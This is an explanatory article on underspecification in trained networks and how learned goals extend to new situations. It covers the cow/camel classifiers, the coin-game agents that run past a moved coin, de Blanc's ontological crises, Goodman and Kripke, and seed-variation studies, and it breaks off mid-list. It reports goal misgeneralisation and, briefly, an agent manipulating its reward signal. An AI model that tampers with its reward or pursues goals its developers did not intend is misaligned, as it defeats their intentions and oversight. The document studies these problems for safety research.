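# Underspecification in trained networks and the open question of how their goals extend to new situations

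## Why one set of training data fits many functions

A machine-learning training process is underspecified when it could produce many different systems that score equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Those systems may behave differently when the inputs change, and their equal scores give a developer no reason to prefer one of them. The problem occurs in image recognition, medicine and language processing. AI safety researchers have a further reason to care about it, because some trained systems behave as if they were pursuing a goal. If the training data determines that goal only for familiar cases, something else must determine what the system pursues in unfamiliar ones.

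### Training and testing a network

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as scores for "cow" and "camel". In between, layers of simple units pass signals to one another, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine which function the network computes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of adjustable values in general-purpose models at billions or trillions. In October 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of a model with a trillion.

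Nobody sets these weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and runs the network on examples that come with the right answer. After each batch of examples an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the right answers. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss of a function f on an input x whose right answer is y. Developers want a function whose average loss is small over everything the source of the data might produce. This average is the risk of f:

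R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

They can only estimate it, since they have a finite sample.

A low loss on the training sample proves little, because a large enough network can memorise it. Developers therefore split their data at random, train the network on one part and score it on the other, the held-out set. The random split ensures that both parts come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of input appear in each with the same frequencies. A good held-out score rules out mere memorising and supports a prediction about the network's average performance on further data from that source, but it supports no prediction about data from elsewhere.

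Two parts of this procedure are random, the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In the language-model experiments in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), as in most such work, a single number called the seed controls both. A developer who changes the seed and reruns an otherwise identical process gets a different network.

A distribution shift is a change between the inputs a network trained on and those it receives later. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect of a mild shift. They trained a network to name the animals in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from the same cameras and from cameras at other sites in the region. The species were the same, and little changed except the scenery. The network misnamed 19% of the animals at the familiar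 sites and 41% at the new ones.

### What it is for training to be underspecified

Underspecification is one possible cause of such a fall in accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many functions with similar risk on the training distribution. The paper writes F∗ for the set of these near-optimal functions. It compares the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions satisfy every equation and nothing in the system singles one out. Having many solutions is harmless when networks with different weights compute the same function, or functions that differ only in unimportant ways. It becomes a problem when members of F∗ give different answers on inputs the network will later receive,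 because a process that responds only to performance on the training distribution may return any of them.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" takes its simplest example from a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In this model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β and D individually. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 12% with the second.

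More recent work finds the same pattern in image classifiers. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique that adjusts a trained classifier to distorted, unlabelled pictures by making its predictions more confident. Five runs that differed only in the random seed minimised the same quantity to nearly the same value, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 33% to 45%. This quantity measures confidence on the new pictures rather than performance on held-out data, so the example stretches the definition of underspecification somewhat, but the difficulty is the one D'Amour and colleagues describe.

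Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which the function with the best held-out score uses the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they judge cancerous. Because a surgeon may know things about the patient that the picture does not show, the ink carries real information about the diagnosis, and a network that ignored it would score worse on held-out pictures. A developer therefore has to give up some held-out accuracy to get a function that will work in a clinic where nobody has yet drawn on the skin. When a problem is underspecified, F∗ already contains a function that uses the right feature and scores as well as any other, but the training process may not return it.

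Retraining with new seeds helps distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, because a structural conflict should push every run towards the same defect, whereas the runs of an underspecified process can differ. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in every application they examined. But agreement between runs doesn't rule out underspecification. The runs may agree because of inductive bias, meaning anything in the training process, other than fit to the data, that makes one function more likely to emerge than another.

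### The epsilon-optimal set

"Similar risk" is loose, and Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tighten it. Let F be the set of functions under consideration and L(f) the risk of f on the training distribution. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the ε-optimal set is

F(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

A function fits the training distribution to within ε if its risk on that distribution is at most ε. If risk is the share of wrong answers, two such functions can disagree on at most 2ε of cases, because each is wrong on at most ε of them. With ε at 1%, they give the same answer at least 98% of the time. At ε = 0, they agree on everything the training distribution produces, so no amount of held-out data from it can distinguish them. The definition doesn't limit how much they can disagree on inputs from outside that distribution.

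Statisticians use a related set, the Rashomon set, which measures the tolerance from the error of the best available model instead of from zero. If errors in the labels mean that no function can be less than 10% wrong, the ε-optimal set at 5% is empty, while the Rashomon set at 5% contains every function that is at most 15% wrong. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also distinguishes an "empirical" Rashomon set, restricted to the near-optimal models that particular training procedures reach. The restriction matters because a set like F(ε) may include many functions that fit the data perfectly but that no training run would find.

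### Cows, camels and four functions

The standard example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. It goes back to Beery and colleagues, who showed that a commercial image-recognition service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, while its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". Suppose, as a simplification, that every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. Animal and background then always occur together, so the data don't determine which of them the label was meant to track.

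We can reduce each picture to two binary features: the animal's shape (1 for cow, 0 for camel) and the background (1 for grass, 0 for sand). The training data contains only the inputs (1,1), labeled "cow", and (0,0), labeled "camel". Two binary features give four possible inputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions that answer "cow" or "camel" for each input. The training data fixes the answers for two inputs. The other two can each have either answer, so four functions fit the data without error.

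| Function | Cow on grass (1,1) | Camel on sand (0,0) | Cow on sand (1,0) | Camel on grass (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| AND (cow shape and grass) | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| OR (cow shape or grass) | cow | camel | cow | cow |

Each of the four functions is a hypothesis, meaning that it is consistent with all the training data. The last two columns are conflict cases, which are inputs where hypotheses that agree on all the training data disagree. All four functions are in the ε-optimal set even at ε = 0. A million more photographs from the same source would not rule out any of them, since each photograph would be another (1,1) or (0,0).

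Lee and colleagues use the same example with two classifiers, one for the animal and one for the background, and point out that the label of a single picture of a cow in the desert would decide between them. That label would not be enough to decide among four hypotheses. If the label is "cow", it rules out background and AND, but animal and OR both still fit, and separating those two takes a labeled picture of a camel on grass.

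The number of hypotheses grows very fast with the number of features. Let there be m binary features, all completely correlated in training. They allow 2^m different inputs, of which training shows two, and each of the 2^m − 2 that remain can take either answer. The number of functions that fit is therefore

2^(2^m − 2)

For m = 2 this gives the four functions above. If every cow in the pictures also wears a bell and no camel does, then m = 3 and the count is 2⁶ = 64. Three of the 64 track a single feature. Others are stranger, like the function that outputs "cow" when an odd number of the three features is present. It fits the training data perfectly but classifies a bell-less cow on grass as a camel. For m = 5 the count is 2³⁰, about a billion.

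Counting hypotheses does not help predict what a trained network will do. On any conflict case, exactly half of the functions that fit the data output "cow", because each function can be paired with another that differs from it only on that input. With three features, the split is 32 to 32. Someone who knew only that a network fitted the data, and who weighted every hypothesis equally, would have to give "cow" a probability of one half on every conflict case, including a cow on sand and a camel on grass.

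In real photographs, the background does not always match the animal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses an artificial version of the problem in which the two match in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the environment. A rule that relies on the background is wrong on the remaining 5%, 3% or 1% of inputs. At a tolerance of 2%, it belongs to the ε-optimal set only in the 99% environment. A few pictures of cows on sand can therefore exclude the background rule if the developer requires an error rate below the frequency of such pictures.

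Even a very large training set may contain too few examples that contradict a misleading association. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) examined errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made on questions about real images, and traced some of them to 124 types of misleading association. The best of 15 vision-language models tested answered 37% of the resulting questions correctly. Because the questions came from one model's mistakes, that figure doesn't measure how such models perform in general, but it shows that misleading associations can survive training on very large and varied collections. *SPELUNKA* (2026) still describes vision-language models as prone to them.

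### What settles the open cases

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small example of training data that fits several rules. A network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules pass a test on held-out pictures of the same kind. The network, which was fully connected (every unit connects to every unit in the next layer), learned position, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. According to the paper, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut. The training data would have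 been the same for both networks, so the difference has to come from their design.

The same thing can happen when a network learns to act. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries out actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game in which the reward was a coin, always placed at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" fit that training equally well, just as animal and background both fit the photographs. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. This happened consistently across several random seeds, so chance differences in the starting weights do not explain it. Something else in the training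 process favoured the end of the level over the coin. If we can call what it favoured a goal, then rewarding the agent for the coin in every training level was not enough to make the coin its goal.

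## What it means for a goal's extension to be unfixed

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, their agents had to do something, although no training level had contained such a case. The way a behaviour or goal learned on the training cases carries over to cases unlike them is its extension. Someone who calls the extension of an agent's goal "unfixed" could mean any of three things:

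- The training data did not fix it. Different behaviour after the shift would have fitted the data just as well.
- The data and the training process together did not fix it. The same process, run again on the same data, could have produced an agent that behaved differently after the shift.
- The finished network did not fix it. Even with every weight in place, nothing yet determined what the agent would do once the coin had moved.

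### Data, training process and finished network

The four functions that fit the pictures of cows and camels already show that data can leave an extension open.

Whether the training process settles a goal's extension is an empirical matter. The process returns weights w = Train(D, s) from data D and seed s. Given both, it returns one network and therefore one extension, provided the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order each time. Without the seed, the process determines only how likely each network is. For a conflict case x, let q(x) be the share of seeds whose network answers "cow". If q(x) is 0 or 1, the process fixes an answer that the data left open. If q(x) is 0.7, the process favours "cow", but the answer still depends on the seed. For the coin agents, the corresponding share seems to have been near 0 or 1, since agents trained from several seeds generally ran past the coin.

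The claim about the finished network is usually false, because once training stops, the network is a definite calculation from inputs to outputs. An image classifier will produce scores for "cow" and "camel" from any photograph of the right size, whether it shows a cow on a beach or television static. A language model typically picks each word partly at random, but its weights fix the probabilities, and the same is true of a game-playing agent and its moves. Developers often cannot predict these outputs without running the network, but the outputs are still determinate. Langosco and colleagues found out what their agents would do by moving the coin, but the agents' weights had already determined it.

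The claim that a goal's extension is unfixed becomes plausible again if the system keeps learning. Its present weights alone then don't determine what it will do next month, because that also depends on what it encounters in the meantime and on its learning rule. Two identical copies sent to different customers may come to behave differently. The classifiers of Shamsi and colleagues kept adjusting in this way after their original training. A language model that only keeps notes is different because its weights don't change. The notes are part of its input, so it still has a fixed distribution over outputs for every combination of notes and request.

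A system might also revise the concepts in which it represents its goal. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about possible future AI with abilities as general as a person's, distinguishes ontic shifts from ontological shifts. In an ontic shift, a system changes its mind about whether a particular thing exists, such as a dog called Fido. In an ontological shift, it changes its mind about a whole class of things, and may conclude that there are no dogs at all because the category is an illusion. If the system's goal is to protect dogs, an ontic shift leaves the goal as clear as before, with one dog more or fewer to protect. After an ontological shift, it is unclear what the goal requires. The essay raises the concern that developers might make a system safe in terms of its effects on human beings, and the system might then stop believing that human beings exist. It argues, without experiments,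 that concepts of everyday objects would probably survive an increase in a system's abilities, whereas theoretical concepts like those of physics probably would not. If so, it is safer to give a system goals about everyday objects such as dogs than goals about theoretical ones such as atoms.

### De Blanc's ontological crises

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) examines the problem for an agent with an explicit goal. The agent has a model of the world, or ontology, and a utility function that assigns each state in the model a number for how desirable it is. Suppose the model is classical physics and the goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which the agent calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, its utility function is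 undefined for every state of the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and holds that the agent must resolve it before it can make plans.

One way to avoid this problem is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the agent's model of the world changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, works this way and maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may seek to manipulate it.

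De Blanc proposes to translate the utility function instead. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U the utility function on the states of O₀. What the agent needs is a map φ from new states to old ones. It can then value a new state by finding the old state to which it corresponds and looking up the utility of that. The correspondence may be uncertain, so φ gives each new state j a probability φ(i, j) of corresponding to each old state i, and the translated utility is an average:

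U₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) U(i)

To find φ, de Blanc looks for the closest match between the workings of the two models. Both models have finitely many states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe in each state. Let ψ be a second map, from old states to new. If φ and ψ are good, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should predict similar observations. De Blanc therefore picks the φ and ψ that make this sum as small as possible:

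Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The sum doesn't include the utility function U, so two agents with the same pair of models but opposite goals would get the same φ.

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for φ and ψ from random starting values and found several solutions that no small change would improve. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, and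 the new middle square corresponded to each of the two old middle squares with probability of about one half. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else.

De Blanc thinks that answer is the most plausible, but allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might instead stand one step short of the end. The second answer is possible because the right end in the old model was also the fourth square from the left. The two descriptions were completely correlated, like the coin and the end of the level, so the utility function could not distinguish them.

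A different goal shows more clearly that the method does not depend on U. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, which was both third from the left and next to the right end. De Blanc's φ gives a utility of 1 to the fourth square of the new corridor and 0.496 to the third, so the agent would stand next to the right end. If its programmers had meant the third square from the left, the method could not have taken that into account.

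De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests setting up the problem differently. The agent could have a single model with utilities for only some of its states, and would have to generalise from these to the rest. A trained network is in a similar position, because its training covers only some situations.

Trained networks differ from De Blanc's agent in important ways, though. A network generally has no explicit utility function to translate. Whatever goal it has is implicit in its weights, and its developers can only infer the goal from its behaviour or from study of its internal workings. A network can also keep acting without a translation. De Blanc's agent cannot plan until it has resolved its crisis, but the coin agents kept running when the coin moved, because their weights already gave an output for the new screen. They went wrong after an ordinary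 change in their surroundings, without needing a new model of the world. De Blanc's crisis would apply more literally to a system that represents its goal in some identifiable form, keeps learning, and replaces the concepts in which it represents that goal.

### Grue and quus

Two well-known puzzles in philosophy have the same structure. The philosopher Nelson Goodman published one of them in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives the definition on which it turns, where t is some future time:

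x is grue if and only if x is examined before t and is green, or x is not examined before t and is blue.

An emerald that has always been blue is grue if nobody examines it before t, so a thing can be grue without changing colour. Suppose that every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one has also been grue, and each observation that supports "all emeralds are green" has a counterpart that supports "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two generalisations conflict over any emerald first examined after t, because the first implies that it is green and the second that it is blue. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition has to do so depends on which terms a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t that are blue and to other things that are green. A speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have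 to mention t to define "green".

Saul Kripke's puzzle, which he found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein and published in 1982, concerns meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* reproduces his definition of a function called quaddition, or "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

In an example of Kripke's, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person always meant quus, so the answer consistent with their past usage is 5. Quus fits every sum the person has done before, as addition does. In a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke points out that the person's past contains only "a finite number of examples instantiating this function". The sceptic asks what fact about the person made "plus" mean addition rather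 than quus.

| Cases so far | Candidates that agree on them | Conflict case | What each candidate gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | Get the coin; get to the end | Coin somewhere else | Go to the coin; go to the end |
| Emeralds examined before t, all green | Green; grue | Emerald first examined after t | Green; blue |
| Sums of numbers below 57 | Plus; quus | 68 + 57 | 125; 5 |
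| Corridor of four squares | Right end; fourth from the left | Corridor of five squares | Fifth square; fourth square |

In Goodman's puzzle, emeralds have a definite colour, but the evidence alone supports incompatible predictions about it. This corresponds to the claim that training data does not fix an extension. Kripke's sceptic goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic lets the speaker consult every fact about their own mind and behaviour, with perfect memory, and still denies that any of these facts amounts to having meant plus.

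One possible reply is that the speaker was disposed to say "125" all along, and would have said it if anyone had asked. The same reply can be made about a finished network, because its weights determine an output for every input and so give it a complete set of dispositions. One of the sceptic's several objections is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so a function that agrees with addition on all the shorter ones and gives 5 after that would match everything the speaker is disposed to say. For a network, this objection hardly matters in practice. If a network can only accept numbers of up to ten digits, it will behave the same whether it "really" computes plus or a function that differs from plus only from eleven digits onward.

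The objection from error is more troublesome. Suppose a person always forgets to carry, and so says that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions settle what the person means, then the person means some function other than addition and computes it correctly, whereas we would like to say that the person means addition and makes a mistake. Similarly, a coin agent that runs past the coin could be described as pursuing the coin badly or as pursuing the end of the level well, and its outputs are the same under both descriptions. So the finished weights fix what the agent will do, but it takes a further argument to show which goal it has.

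Both puzzles have many proposed solutions, including Goodman's own, that we project "green" because people have projected it so often before.

### The argument for arbitrariness

Some people conclude from such considerations that the goal of a trained system in a new situation is arbitrary. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Training constrains behaviour only on the training distribution.
2. Many extensions agree there and differ later, including in the goal pursued.
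3. Inductive bias selects among them.
4. That bias does not respond to what makes an extension right.
5. Therefore, the goal that the system pursues after a shift is arbitrary.

"Arbitrary" here has to mean that whatever selected the goal had no suitable connection with what would have made it the right one. It cannot mean "without a cause", since premise 3 gives a cause. Kripke's sceptic uses the word in much this way, calling the answer "125" arbitrary unless something about the speaker justifies it. A mere habit of giving that answer would not count as a justification.

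Premise 1 is nearly trivial if it concerns the loss, which training computes only on training examples. It is false if it concerns everything training does, because each adjustment that improves the network's output for one photograph also changes its outputs for photographs it has never received. The claim about the loss is enough for the argument, since the effect on other inputs falls under inductive bias. But anyone who applies the argument to a particular system must still show that the situations of interest lie outside the training distribution. That is easy for the coin game and much harder for a language model, whose training text is so large and varied that its developers cannot say with confidence what it leaves out.

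An extension can also be practically unfixed for a kind of case that did occur in training. For example, a few pictures of cows on sand do not rule out identifying cows by their background if those pictures are rarer than the errors a developer tolerates.

Premise 2 requires rival functions that training actually produces, not just functions that fit the data. Researchers can look for them by comparing how retrained networks with matching held-out scores behave on conflict cases. The phrase "including in the goal pursued" needs further evidence, because two classifiers that disagree about a cow on sand need not be pursuing anything, and an agent that flails about after a shift has not acquired a new goal. An agent that stays competent but steers towards something other than what its developers intended would support this part of the premise, preferably if it did so across many different conflict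 cases.

Premise 3 needs evidence, because when several hypotheses fit the data, chance rather than inductive bias may determine which one training returns. Where q(x) is close to one half, the result depends mostly on the seed, and inductive bias explains little. To support the premise, an experimenter would hold the data constant, change some part of the training process, and see whether the extension changes across many seeds. The stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues suggests the sort of result to expect, since their fully connected network learned a rule based on position that a convolutional network could not have learned. If the experiment failed to support the premise, the goal would be hardly less arbitrary, because chance is no better connected to the right answer than an inductive bias is.

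Most of the dispute concerns premise 4. A quick argument for it starts with two teams that train agents on the same coin levels, with the same rewards, process and seed. One team wants an agent that gets coins, and the other wants one that gets to the end of the level. The two training runs are the same calculation and return the same agent, so when the coin moves, the agent will not do what one of the teams wanted. Training did not respond to the difference between the teams' aims because nothing in the calculation represented it.

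The quick argument assumes that the teams' intentions make no difference to the design or the data. Real developers choose both to suit a purpose, and change them when the results are poor. The argument also doesn't rule out that a bias could be reliable without responding to anyone's intention in each case. People who label pictures "cow" almost always mean the animal, so a process biased towards the shapes of animals would usually extend the label correctly, even though it would fail the rare developer who wanted a grass detector. Supporting premise 4 in a form strong enough for the conclusion would require showing that the biases of actual training processes match what people intend no more often than an unrelated bias would.

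Such a comparison also needs a standard for the right extension. The obvious standard is the developers' intention, but they too have considered only a finite number of cases. If their intention did not distinguish the coin from the end of the level, there would be no right extension for the bias to depart from. Similarly, a word's past use can fail to determine which of two things it refers to.

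## Equally good networks that behave differently after a shift

Premise 2 of the argument for arbitrariness is true only if training processes return networks that agree on the training distribution and differ elsewhere. Differences in predictions are easier to test for than differences in goals, because a researcher can count a classifier's answers without deciding whether it has goals. Earlier experiments found differences in predictions on small artificial tasks, and two papers from 2019 and 2020 established them for networks trained on ordinary data.

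### The stress-test protocol

D'Amour and colleagues defined underspecification and devised a test for it. They repeat a training process several times, changing only something that ought not to matter, usually the seed, and check that the resulting networks score almost equally on held-out data. Then they run a stress test, which measures something the held-out score does not. This test may use shifted data, compare accuracy across subgroups of the ordinary test data, or alter an input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged.

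The researchers look for differences between the networks, not for a fall in the average score. They check whether the spread in scores after the shift is large, for instance compared with the spread in held-out scores. They also check whether a network's held-out score predicts how well it does after the shift, since a developer could then use held-out scores to pick the best network. Finally, they check whether the differences are systematic or just reflect luck in which examples the test contains.

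One of their case studies used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different random seeds. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a scaled-up classifier first trained on another large collection of pictures. The BiT copies shared that first stage of training and differed only in the random choices of the second. They then tested all the networks on artificially degraded versions of the ImageNet test pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, in percentage points.

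| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. It was hard to predict a network's accuracy on one kind of degraded picture from its accuracy on ordinary pictures or on other kinds of degraded ones.

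The ObjectNet row looks less dramatic, with all 50 ResNets about 26% accurate, but the networks often disagreed about individual pictures. Any two of them gave different labels to about 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones. Still, a developer who saw only the accuracy figures would not know how much the networks disagreed.

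In a second case study, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final training stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The copies differed more in how well they separated diseased from healthy eyes on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. The fifth camera's set was much smaller (287 cases against 3,712), which alone would increase the spread, but a statistical test that allowed for the sizes gave a probability of 0.007 for a difference this large arising by chance.

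Two of the ten copies also had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Calibration is how well predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease. If a clinic bought the new camera and referred every patient above a fixed predicted risk, the patients it referred could depend on which copy it had installed, even though no test on the old cameras would have given it a reason to choose one copy over the other.

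### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied a single language task in more detail, which was to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, and trained 100 copies of it further on MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs. The copies began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

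All 100 copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate on held-out MNLI pairs, and two copies agreed on 93% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which was built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. This often works in MNLI, but it fails when the subject and object are swapped, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%.

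Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy was only modestly able to tell subject from object. All the copies relied on the shortcut, some completely and others partly. The variation was concentrated in the swapped sentences, one of the six main categories in HANS, and the copies were reasonably consistent on the other five. On passives, for example, no copy got more than 4% right on questions such as whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". In terms of q(x), the share of seeds that give a particular answer, training led almost every seed to the same wrong answer on passives, but the answer on swapped sentences depended on the seed.

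McCoy and colleagues suggest an explanation in terms of the loss, which can be pictured as a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill to the bottom of a valley. They think many valleys are about equally deep, which would make the choice among them "essentially arbitrary" and easy for the seed to change. Later work supports part of this picture. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did relatively well on this part of HANS lie in a separate valley from those that failed. The two groups therefore seem to have found different solutions, rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

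McCoy and colleagues guessed that the copies would vary even more if BERT's pretraining were also repeated. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five larger BERTs with different seeds and fine-tuned 20 copies of each on MNLI. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results. All 100 copies were between 83.4% and 84.4% accurate on MNLI, and their ranking on MNLI was almost unrelated to their ranking on HANS.

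### How much of the spread is noise

A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good networks will rarely get exactly the same score. This sampling effect could account for the spread in scores between seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested this with hundreds of thousands of networks and found that it explains most of the spread on ordinary test data.

Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, changing only the random seed. Their test accuracies differed by up to 1.4 percentage points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

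The same data give an estimate of the real differences. Let eᵢ be the share of networks that misclassify picture i, out of n pictures. If a network's mistakes on different pictures were independent, the variance of the test error would be

(1/n²) Σᵢ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Any variance beyond what the formula predicts indicates that some networks really are better than others. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points and Jordan observed 0.149, so the real differences between networks have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

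The networks' accuracy varied more under distribution shift. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test distribution and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same kinds of object. These estimates exclude noise from the choice of test images. On two other shifted test sets, the variance was at least six times that on ImageNet-V2, a second collection meant to resemble the ordinary test set. The differences are still small. In Jordan's illustration, a developer would need about 50 training runs to expect a pair of networks whose accuracy on the sketches differed by more than one point. But networks with the same overall accuracy could still disagree about many individual sketches.

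Checks by D'Amour and colleagues support the same conclusion. The ResNets' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures varied about as much as random errors would produce, but their accuracy on ObjectNet varied more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.002). The results for ten networks that diagnose skin conditions are less clear. Accuracy seemed to vary more between runs for some skin types than overall. But when the researchers shuffled the skin types at random to see how much variation chance would create, only one of the four types they tested gave a low p-value, 0.03. With four tests, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that low even if every difference is noise. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

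Noise is not a plausible explanation for the differences on the swapped sentences in HANS. The standard deviation in accuracy across the 100 copies was 17 points. Even if the test had contained only 100 such pairs, independent errors would have produced a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

Noise is a more plausible explanation for differences between seeds when the test is poor. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias in language models. They suspect the variation comes from small tests with badly written items rather than from real differences in bias. A wide spread on a stress test is therefore weak evidence of real differences between networks until someone has checked how reliable the test is.

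### Language models trained from different seeds

The BERT experiments concern classifiers built on an older language model. Current language models generate text, and repeating their pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict general text, is expensive. For the PolyPythias collection, van der Wal and colleagues repeated the pretraining of an existing model at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They trained each size nine more times with different seeds, which makes ten runs per size, including the original.

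Many of the measurements were stable across runs. Models of the same size learned at about the same pace, reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and encoded grammatical information in similar ways. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and in both the loss had jumped suddenly during training. These outliers are less worrying than the copies of BERT because a developer who watched the loss would have had a warning.

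Models with similar accuracy did not always give the same answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models trained from different seeds using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at around 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they will agree on 25% of questions by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. But these were ordinary test questions, and the models were small enough to get many of them wrong. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from weak models guessing differently rather than from competent models following different rules.

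Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the same models' probabilities for the next word. They took pairs of models that differed only in the seed, gave both the same text, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. The divergence changed in four phases:

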